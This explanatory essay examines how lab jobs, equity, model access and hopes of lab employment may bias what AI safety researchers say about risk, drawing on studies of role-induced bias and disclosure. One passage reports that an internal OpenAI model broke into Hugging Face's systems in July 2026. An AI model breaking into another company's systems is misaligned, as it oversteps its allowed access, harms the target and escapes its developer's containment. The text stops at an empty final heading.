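# How lab jobs, company shares and model access may affect what AI safety researchers say about risk

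## Labs, safety researchers and evaluators, and who depends on whom

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of the people best placed to judge how dangerous those systems are have ties to the same companies. Some work there. Others hope to work there, hold shares from an earlier job, have signed agreements about what they may disclose, or need a company's permission to test its models. Any of these ties can create a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could sway a judgement others rely on, whether or not it does. Researchers with such a stake may warn less often, or more mildly, than they would without it. But employees of these companies have signed some of the most prominent warnings so far.

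### Who does what

The companies are usually called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. "Lab" is slightly misleading, since all of them sell products and have investors to satisfy. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, so the value of their shares depends almost entirely on it. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta hold shares in large listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising.

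Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An Anthropic employee who warns about AI can fairly claim to be serving the company's purpose, even if the warning costs its shareholders money.

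A safety team works inside a lab to find and reduce the dangers of the lab's own models. In July 2026 lab employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, listed in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, included people in a range of safety jobs, such as OpenAI's head of safety, Anthropic's "alignment stress-testing lead" (alignment is the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and a Meta security engineer who works on "frontier risk evals". People in such jobs see unreleased models, raw test results and internal incidents that outsiders learn about late or never. They also work for the executives whose decisions they assess.

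An evaluator is an outside body that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety measures. Some are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. It does accept free model access and a large supply of free tokens, the units of text labs use to measure and bill usage.

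METR's tie to the labs is access, and most of its published testing has relied on it. Of the 15 evaluation reports on the page for METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 came from partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR has proposed that labs give it more access, so that it can analyse their internal incidents and check whether an AI agent working inside the company could do serious harm unnoticed, which nobody can do from outside.

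Labs also depend on researchers with rare skills and on outsiders who can vouch for their safety work. By the end of 2025, competition for staff was so fierce that Fortune (2025) described the balance of power as having shifted, for the time being, to the most sought-after employees. People also move between labs and evaluators. METR's staff page includes Rif A. Saurous, who signed the July 2026 letter as a principal research scientist at Google.

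### How lab pay works

Lab staff receive a salary and equity, which is a stake in the company. The equity can be worth far more than the salary. Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that this average is higher than at any earlier technology startup. Equity mostly comes as stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later.

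Employees earn their share grant in instalments, a process called vesting. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the standard startup arrangement as a four-year schedule with a one-year "cliff", the date on which the first instalment vests. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant of 4,800 shares that vests monthly after the cliff. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. On her first anniversary, 1,200 shares vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that. If she resigns after two and a half years, she keeps 3,000 shares and loses the other 1,800. Many technology companies make new grants during employment, so even a long-serving employee usually has unvested shares to lose.

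Companies set a vesting cliff to avoid giving stock to people who leave quickly or turn out to be a poor fit. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December. According to HR Grapevine (2025), the aim was to let new employees take risks without worrying about being dismissed before they received their first shares. The change removes the period in which a dismissed new hire would get no shares, but employees who leave still forfeit the unvested part of their grant.

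Staff can turn vested shares into cash only by selling them. Those at Google or Meta can sell on the stock exchange, within their employer's trading rules. Private companies have no such market, so their staff mainly sell through tender offers, in which the company, or investors it has invited, buys shares from staff at a set price. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in summer 2026, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. Earlier sales, of $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, had brought in outside buyers, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not announced a date by August, as 李 noted in *IPO前再套现*.

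A company that runs an employee share sale decides when it happens and who may take part. Anthropic opened its early 2026 sale to current and former employees with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy, likely in part because some expected a better price after a stock market listing, according to 金融界. If so, they chose to keep more of their wealth in their employer.

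That listing came on 18 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing when they can't sell their shares. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Directors, officers, and current and former staff, except the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further batches can be sold between 15 December and 2 February, a much larger one after the annual results, and the rest over the following year.

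EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the average employee's equity at $43.9 million, before tax and before the price employees must pay to use their options. It multiplied the roughly 2.8 billion shares tied to employee options and stock units by the offer price of $83, then divided by some 5,300 employees. Holdings vary widely, and at least 400 early hires stand to be worth $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The EconoTimes figures imply an average of about 528,000 shares per employee, so each dollar off the share price takes roughly half a million dollars off the average holding, on paper. The price fell by $23 between the first trade on Wednesday and the close on Friday.

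### Three kinds of risk statement

A risk statement is a public claim about the danger posed by AI in general, one company's conduct, or one particular model. A researcher's tie to a lab may make one of these kinds of claim harder to make without affecting the others.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter published that June by a group of current and former lab employees, lists dangers up to and including a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". That warning is grave, but it accuses no company of anything. A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public (OpenAI's departure agreements, which came to light in 2024, are the best-known case). A former employee who had signed one could still repeat the extinction warning on television without breaking her promise.

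She could not say that the company cut its safety testing from six weeks to one to meet a launch date. Her promise covers statements about the company's conduct, even if newspapers have already reported that conduct. A confidentiality agreement, by contrast, bars her from revealing information that isn't public, so she would have to keep quiet about the shortened testing while it was secret but could criticise it freely once it was known.

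An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test the developer's next model before release has a reason to soften its findings about models already released, such as a finding that one gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. It has no comparable reason to play down the risks of AI in general. METR's staff, for example, write on the organisation's own website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people.

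An employer may even welcome a general warning. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to deliberately slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A lab seems unlikely to help its staff draft a letter about promises the lab itself had broken.

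The three kinds of claim can overlap. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Any report of this is a claim about the model and also about how well OpenAI had contained it. General warnings are also easier for an employee to make when they are mild. If she says that AI carries serious risks, she has said nothing against her employer, but if she says that it will probably kill everyone, listeners will want to know why she and the company are building it.

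### The case on each side

The first reason for worry is that insiders know things about the labs that outsiders don't. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that, while governments lacked effective oversight of the labs, few people other than current and former staff could hold the companies to account, and that broad confidentiality agreements hindered them. If an insider plays down a danger that only insiders can see, no outsider can correct the record. These insiders have tens of millions of dollars in company stock, or careers that depend on the goodwill of four or five employers.

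Even the July 2026 letter offers this side some support. Of the 1,134 people on the list that akrolsmir copied, 267 withheld their names. By one count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 4% of the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the evening of 28 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warmly endorsed the letter but thought it got so many signatures partly because it did not spell out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, called it "softpedaling". None of this proves that anyone held back out of self-interest. An employee might decline to sign because she disagreed, and drafters of joint letters tone them down to gain signatures.

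The first argument against worry comes from the same letter. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees had signed it by September, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief executive of Anthropic. Several signatories made much stronger statements under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Anthropic's employees signed at the highest rate of the three labs (9.8%, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind), even though the company was months away from an enormous stock market listing. If financial interests kept employees quiet, Anthropic's should have been less likely to sign than most.

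That comparison is weaker than it looks. Anthropic presents itself as the lab that takes AI risk most seriously, so it attracts people who already worry about it, and its employees could see that signing was safe because their chief executive had signed. More importantly, the letter was a general statement about risk, while the 2024 letter was partly a complaint about conduct. The 2024 signatories said that the companies might be failing to deal with the risks, and asked them to stop using agreements that forbid criticism. The Hill counted 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. The later letter, published two years afterward, made no accusations against any company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It had a hundred times as many signatories, and the proportion who hid their names was about half as large. AI had become far more capable in between and the labs had hired thousands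 of people, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. But the difference is roughly what one would expect if ties to the labs discouraged criticism of the labs much more than they discouraged alarm about AI.

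## How a personal stake can change a belief, its wording or who gets to speak

Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter that criticised the labs. Ties to the labs may have kept that number down in three ways. Some employees may have sincerely come to believe that their company was behaving well. Others may have thought it was behaving badly but kept quiet. Some of the people most likely to object may never have taken a job at a lab, so they had nothing first-hand to report.

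### Three channels and their traces

Motivated belief is a sincere belief shifted by what the believer stands to gain from holding it. Self-censorship is withholding or softening one's view for fear of the consequences. Selection is a change in who is in a position to speak, rather than in what any one person believes or says.

Suppose a researcher with no stake in any lab puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She joins a lab, and a year later she believes and says 10%. If the job caused the change by giving her a reason to want the lower number, that is motivated belief. If she still believes 20% but says 10%, or avoids the question, she is censoring herself. Selection can change the average estimate inside a lab even if no one changes her belief or how she states it. If five researchers at a lab say 30% and five say 10%, the average is 20%. If the five who say 30% resign, the average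 falls to 10%.

The difference matters in practice. Legal protection for people who speak out may help a researcher who is censoring herself, but it does nothing for one who sincerely sees nothing to warn about. Each channel should also leave a different trace:

| Channel | What she says in private or anonymously | What happens when the tie ends |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated belief | The same as in public | Her view drifts back slowly, or not at all |
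| Self-censorship | Something more alarming than in public | She speaks more freely once the pressure has gone |
| Selection | The same as in public | Her view stays put, but the average view inside the lab moves as people come and go |

What a researcher says after leaving a lab is easy to misread. If she sells her shares and still says that AI is fairly safe, she may be holding on to a belief that her stake shaped, or she may have had good reasons for it all along. If she sounds more alarmed, she may at last be saying what she always thought, or her new colleagues may have persuaded her. Resigning also doesn't always end the pressure, since she may still own shares or be bound by an agreement.

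### Lawsuits and audits

The best evidence that a stake can change belief itself comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a side, so they can't have chosen the side they already agreed with. If the experimenters also collect estimates privately and pay for accuracy, participants have little reason to say anything they don't believe.

In 1993 the economists George Loewenstein and Linda Babcock, with two colleagues, gave 160 students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. Half the students played the motorcyclist and half the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each student predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the motorcyclists' predictions averaged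 $14,527 more than the drivers', and the settlements they thought fair averaged $17,709 more. The gap in predictions was nearly half the actual award of $30,560. Pairs who disagreed more were more likely to fail to settle, which cost them money.

According to Stark and Milyavsky, offering €100 didn't reduce the bias in a later experiment with a mock criminal case. This makes it less likely that the students were biased because their reward for an accurate prediction, only a dollar, was too small to make them try hard.

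The bias seems to arise while people are reading the evidence. When the experimenters let people read the whole file before learning which side they were on, the bias shrank substantially and almost every pair settled quickly, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. Both groups had the same stake when they made their predictions, but only one group knew its side while reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, therefore attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also found signs of it in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

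People assigned a side in a dispute can start to favor it within an hour. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading and then predicted the real outcome. Most had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier. Over half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. Students who had played judges fell in between. In some classes, half the students also saw a reminder to answer as neutral observers, which made no detectable difference.

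People can also stay biased after they stop representing a side and have nothing left to gain from it. Spamann cites Engel and Glockner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014) as evidence of this. The finding fits the idea that motivated beliefs fade slowly, but a laboratory experiment can't show how long a belief formed over years at an AI lab would take to fade.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested experienced professionals, 139 auditors at one of the four biggest accounting firms in the United States. Each read five cases in which a company had used doubtful accounting. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had reason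 to be on guard against bias, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

Moore and colleagues then tested whether money was responsible. They recruited 112 members of the public to play the buyer of a company, its seller and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenters a private valuation, with a bonus if it came close to that of eight professors of accounting and finance, who had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents earned a flat fee, some a commission on their client's result, and some whatever future business the client chose to give them. The form of pay made no significant difference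 to the private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a slanted figure, gave valuations that favoured their clients.

If that holds for AI, a researcher who gave away all her shares but kept her job would still be exposed to bias, because she would still work for people whose preferences she knows. The shares may still matter, though. Moore and colleagues had only 56 agents across the three kinds of pay, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. And an experiment with a few dollars at stake is weak evidence of how an average holding of $43.9 million affects a person's judgement.

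### Drug trials

In medicine, an analysis by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, drew on 48 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that the sponsored studies were more likely to find that a treatment worked and to conclude that it was beneficial. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* says its results were much the same as those of earlier reviews.

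*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives more recent figures that fit this pattern. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of the 106 with mixed funding.

These numbers show that funding and results go together in thousands of cases, but not why. Investigators may interpret ambiguous data in the sponsor's favor, which would be motivated belief. They may see a problem and leave it out of the write-up. Or a company may pay for large trials only of drugs that already look good, in which case sponsored trials would come out better even if every trial were honest. Comparisons between the views of lab staff and outsiders have the same problem, because staff aren't randomly assigned to labs.

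### "I never think about my shares"

A lab employee who says she never thinks about her shares is probably telling the truth, but they may still affect which arguments she finds convincing. If they do, she wouldn't notice the bias by examining her own thoughts.

Dana, in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, uses a distinction from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich to explain how a personal stake can change a belief. When people like a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?" and settle for one decent argument, but when they dislike it, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a flaw. Either way, they feel they are weighing the evidence. They judge other people's bias by looking at those people's circumstances. In one survey of trainee doctors, 61% said that drug companies' promotions didn't influence their own practice, but only 16% believed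 the same of other doctors.

Both of those answers could be honest, so Dana also cites a study that compared such denials with behaviour. Drug companies paid for 20 doctors from one institution to attend seminars about two of their products. Beforehand, all but one denied that the seminars would influence them. Afterwards, the institution's use of both drugs rose compared with its earlier use and with the national average.

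Admitting to some bias doesn't solve the problem, because people underestimate it. The buyers' agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment thought their role had lowered their private valuations by $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for how professionals become compromised without noticing.

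A conflict of interest creates a risk of bias, but often no bias results. The auditors who imagined working for the company still rejected its accounts 71% of the time. Judging by the auditors on the investor's side, about 21 of every 29 approvals they gave would have happened anyway. Dismissing every approval because of who was paying would therefore have been wrong in most cases.

Spamann points out that when people on opposite sides make different predictions from the same material, at least one side must be wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. If lab staff were less worried than independent researchers, the staff might be too relaxed, the independents might be too alarmed, or the staff might know something reassuring.

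### What disclosure can do

The usual remedy is to make people declare their interests. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) note in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* that rules on auditors' independence are based on the assumption that disclosing a conflict reduces bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close sent them suggestions. Some of the advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were higher, whether or not those estimates were right.

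When those advisers had to disclose how they earned their money, they suggested even higher figures than advisers with the same incentive who disclosed nothing. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than if they had never heard about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel freer to slant their advice once they have warned people about the conflict.

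Disclosure looks better in some conditions in later experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest did so more often when they would have to disclose it. In other experiments, advisers slanted their advice less when they worried that a second adviser would expose the slant. Disclosure therefore seems to work best when people can still refuse the conflict or when someone else can check what they say.

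An evaluator can avoid some conflicts of interest but not others. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't give up model access and still test unreleased models. A lab employee could in principle sell some of her shares, but she would lose her inside view if she left the lab. If she opens an essay on AI risk with "I work at OpenAI and own shares in it", her readers learn that they should be careful, but not how far to adjust her estimate, or whether to adjust it at all. Disclosure also doesn't correct for who gets hired, because people who never got the job have no such stake to disclose.

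### Does any of this carry over to AI?

Bias depends on ambiguity, and estimates of catastrophe are very ambiguous. Martin, summarising an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore on why good accountants do bad audits, reports that very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements. Auditors at least have accounting standards to argue about, but two researchers who put the chance of human extinction at 5% and 50% have no standard to appeal to and no past cases to count.

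Experience will not correct them either. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) argue that people in legal disputes could discover their bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than they expected, and that even then many would blame the judge. Nobody can learn about extinction through repeated experience, but if a researcher claims that a particular model helps novices make a pathogen, another team with access can repeat the test. So researchers have the most room for motivated belief when they make general forecasts about AI, but the most reason to please a lab when they discuss that lab or its models.

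The comparison with drug companies fits the labs better than it fits individual researchers. A drug company chooses which trials to run and influences how they're written up, and a lab has similar control over the safety tests it runs on its own models. The lawsuit experiments are a closer comparison for a researcher giving her opinion in an interview.

Those experiments also have a weakness as evidence about AI safety researchers. The students had no opinion about the motorcycle accident until someone assigned them a side, and they knew exactly what that side wanted. Many AI safety researchers were worried about AI long before a lab hired them, and some chose the job because of that worry. They may also work for executives who warn about AI. Anthropic's chief executive signed the July 2026 letter, so an employee who leaned towards her boss's general view of AI would lean towards alarm. If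 worried people are more likely to go into safety work, that would also make the field more alarmed.

Lab employees also differ from auditors in who would suffer if they stayed silent. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that an auditor who refuses to approve a client's accounts upsets people she knows and may lose the contract at once, whereas the investors she protects are strangers who would suffer later. A lab employee who warns of risk faces similar immediate consequences, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill her and her family too. That gives her a strong reason to want the truth, but it also makes a forecast of catastrophe unwelcome, and people look harder for flaws in claims they dislike. Outsiders would die too, so this reaction can't explain a difference between their views and those of lab staff.

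An early fear of AI may even make a researcher more prone to motivated belief about her own employer's conduct. Moore and colleagues note that people who notice that their past actions clash with their beliefs often revise the beliefs, since they can't change the actions. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and who helps a company build it, has such a clash unless she also thinks the company makes that outcome less likely.

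A researcher can also choose the standard by which she judges her lab. In an experiment that Dana recounts, people divided money between themselves and another participant who had done a similar job. Those who had worked longer but finished less kept more than half, and so did those who had finished more in less time. Each group had found a principle of fairness that favoured it. A researcher can likewise compare her lab with its most careless competitor instead of with what safety would require, and almost any lab except the most careless one will pass that comparison.

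Listing the weaknesses of one's own case may be a partial defence. Babcock and colleagues had 98 business students negotiate the motorcycle lawsuit and asked half of them to list the problems with their side first. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 with the exercise and $21,783 without it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle was 4% rather than 35%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had only made them expect it in their opponents. But Stark and Milyavsky report that a similar exercise didn't work when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases, perhaps because the lawyers had more invested in the outcome. In their own study of 468 law students, listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions of the award but not in judgements of what would be fair. The exercise might therefore help a lab employee more with estimating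 the chance of a catastrophe than with judging whether their company is acting responsibly.

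## The hope of a job at a lab

A researcher who has never worked at a lab may still have a stake in one, because she hopes to work there. The argument that this hope keeps people quiet has four steps:

1. Labs offer a large share of the safety jobs that researchers most want.
2. The people who hire for those jobs would hold alarming or critical statements against a candidate.
3. Candidates believe this.
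4. So some of them tone down what they say, or say nothing, before anyone at a lab has asked them to.

Candidates who believe that labs penalize criticism could hold back even if labs actually ignored it. If labs secretly turned critics away, the result would be selection rather than self-censorship.

### How many of the jobs are at labs

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a few months of funded research under an experienced mentor. MATS, the largest of these programmes, had trained 446 fellows by January 2026. According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded startups. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the 80% includes independent researchers living on grants. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*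 reports that over 80% of that programme's first cohort work full-time in AI safety, at employers that include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the British and American government institutes. Neither figure shows how many fellows took jobs at labs.

More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's own fellowship since early 2025, each spending four months on a project that an Anthropic researcher proposed. Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company full-time. For them the fellowship worked as a job trial, which gave them good reason not to annoy their supervisors.

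*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 620 people worked in technical safety in September 2025. Only about 15% of them were at the labs, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Britain's AI Security Institute alone had 50. These estimates are rough, and readers objected that they miss many academics and anyone whose employer doesn't call itself a safety organisation.

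The figure for Anthropic is probably out of date, too. Even if only 100 of its fellows had finished the programme, more than 35 would have joined the staff, which is nearly the count's total for everyone working on safety at the company. Job-seekers also care more about vacancies than existing posts. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while the technical field as a whole is growing by 21% a year according to the count. If both rates are roughly right, the labs' share of new jobs is well above 15%.

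### Pay inside and outside the labs

A few nonprofits now pay salaries close to the labs'. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertised $350,000 to $500,000 a year. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional people. *Careers* describes METR's base salaries as competitive with those of top labs.

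Labs pay more because they can offer equity, which nonprofits can't. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* roughly estimates a frontier-lab researcher's total pay at $1 million a year, based on OpenAI staff below the superstar level. Someone who took a METR job at the middle of its pay range would give up about two-thirds of that. Most alternatives pay far less than METR. Kidd thought that research scientists at FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, earned about $100,000 to $170,000, though he added that FAR.AI might have raised its pay recently. Government institutes must follow public-sector pay rules and generally can't match the labs either. Epoch AI estimates that a postdoctoral researcher at a university earns about $50,000.

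So good pay elsewhere weakens the argument, but mainly for the few dozen people METR can employ. It also weakens it little for researchers who want a lab job for the work itself. Some safety work, such as building safeguards into a commercial model without making it worse at everything else, is hard to do outside a lab. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 because he thought he might do the most good by helping to write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. A researcher with his motives would lose something by becoming unwelcome at labs, even if she didn't care about money.

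People also leave labs to work for outside evaluators. Beth Barnes worked on alignment at OpenAI before she founded METR. A lab employee who might like to make a similar move has a reason to protect her reputation for candour, which counters any wish to please her current employer. But because people move in both directions, an evaluator's staff also have a reason to stay on good terms with labs. METR has rules on conflicts of interest, but they can't stop employees from thinking about where they will work next.

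### Do labs turn critics away?

A lab that rejects a candidate for her criticism has no reason to tell her so, which would make such rejections hard to document even if they were common. The way the field hires makes them even harder to spot. In late 2025 John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that candidates benefit most from having worked directly with the employer or having a strong recommendation from someone the employer trusts. Organisations have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire wastes supervision that is already scarce. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 21 of the 123 respondents named a mentor's reference as one of the ways the programme had helped them.

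Many of those mentors work at labs. A mentor who disliked something a candidate had written could give her a lukewarm reference, perhaps without noticing why, and nobody would call it a penalty. That possibility isn't evidence that it happens. Teichman's interviewees said they wanted qualities such as judgement about which research is worth doing, speed, clear communication and the ability to work alone, though a manager who screened out critics might not tell an interviewer.

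Labs have hired people who think AI could be catastrophic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, a view he thought his earlier public writing had already made plain. He added that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing such a disaster or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, and he still started the job.

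Criticising one lab doesn't rule out a job at another. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, publicly accused the company of neglecting safety when he resigned in May 2024, and he joined Anthropic later that month. Of the seven people who signed the 2024 letter criticising the labs by name, at least three (William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler) appear to have later worked at Anthropic. Another, Neel Nanda, signed while working at Google DeepMind. He also selects and mentors MATS fellows, so at least one person whose references carry weight is unlikely to punish a candidate for signing something similar.

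These cases show that labs have no blanket ban on hiring people who are alarmed or critical. They are weak evidence about an ordinary applicant's chances, because all of these people had strong reputations before they spoke out, and nobody knows how many lesser-known critics applied and failed. The three who went to Anthropic had also come from OpenAI, and a company may be happy to hire its rival's critics.

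A candidate who has publicly accused the lab she is applying to of wrongdoing would be a harder test. Carlsmith's post comes close. He wrote that it was bad that Anthropic used to have secret nondisparagement agreements, but by then Anthropic had already abandoned the practice and offered him the job. A student who published the same criticism a month before her interview would be taking a bigger risk.

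Carlsmith supports an enforced worldwide agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to make it safe, but he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own while others carry on. His case, like that of the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", suggests that a lab will tolerate support for a slowdown that binds everyone. These cases don't show how a lab would treat someone who thinks the lab should close tomorrow. A hiring manager could reasonably reject an applicant for believing that nobody should be doing the work, and most people with that view presumably never apply. If labs employ few of them, that could easily be because they chose not to apply rather than because of any penalty.

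### What candidates fear

Competition for entry-level places is so strong that even a small chance of a penalty could affect what applicants say. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made about 120 offers, or about one for every eighteen applicants. Kidd estimated that applications were growing by 40% to 70% a year, much faster than the field. A junior researcher facing those odds may well decide that a blog post attacking a lab isn't worth the risk, even if she thinks most of the selection panel would admire her for writing it.

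Experienced researchers are in a much better position. Hiring managers have told MATS that they have money and vacancies but struggle to find people who are good enough, so a lab that rejected a strong candidate for her opinions would lose someone hard to replace. The pressure should therefore fall mainly on people at the start of their careers. They also know the fewest secrets, so the public loses less when they keep quiet than when an insider does. But it may lose criticism of what labs have published, such as their safety policies and test results, which an outsider can judge well.

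There is little direct evidence that job candidates hold back their views on risk. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that some of them feared retaliation, given the history of such cases across the industry, and several withheld their names. But they were current and former employees, who had more to lose than a job offer. Anonymity also doesn't show whether someone fears a current employer, a future one or strangers on the internet.

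Carlsmith made the remark most relevant to candidates when he considered the arguments against joining Anthropic. One was that the company already employs too much of the field's talent, and among the harms he listed was "messing with people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic in particular". Others included groupthink and relying too heavily on a single company. He called the concern real and said he was adding to the problem by joining, but he thought this particular job was worth it. He also saw some benefit in having so many safety researchers in one place, since each has more colleagues working on similar problems.

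Carlsmith knows the field well, and his remark counts against his own decision, which makes it more credible. He gave no examples, though, and hoping for a job is only one way the concentration could affect people. A researcher whose friends and former colleagues have all moved to Anthropic may hesitate to criticize it even if she would never apply, and better pay at nonprofits wouldn't change that. Carlsmith's remark is also about criticism of one company, so it isn't evidence that candidates play down the danger of AI in general.

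A better test would be to survey researchers anonymously about what they had decided not to publish, and compare the answers of those who were looking for lab jobs with the answers of those who weren't. Without this kind of evidence, readers can't tell a candidate who withheld criticism from one who had none.

### Should career advisers list lab jobs?

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, runs a job board that has long included jobs at AI labs. In July 2024 the post *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritise serious work on existential safety. It concluded that organisations that cared about safety should stop helping OpenAI recruit, though some individuals might still be right to work there. The author also favoured removing Anthropic's jobs, but thought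 the case for that was less clear.

80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. It kept those because, in its view, a listing gives readers a chance to work on an important problem and doesn't endorse the employer. A year earlier it had recommended leading labs more broadly, partly as places to learn quickly and gain an impressive credential. Critics replied that inexperienced readers would take a listing as a recommendation anyway, and that people who learned the field inside a lab would get a distorted idea of what safety work is.

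If the hope of a lab job does keep people quiet, advisers who steer people towards lab jobs are giving more people a reason not to offend the labs, as the critics could point out. One reply is that someone will fill these jobs, and if worried people stay away, the staff who see unreleased models and internal incidents will be people who worry less, and fewer of them will see anything to warn about. The strength of that reply depends on how freely staff can speak. Advisers who list the jobs could at least urge applicants, before accepting one, to settle what they will be allowed to publish, as Carlsmith did with Anthropic.

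## Speaking publicly while employed at a lab

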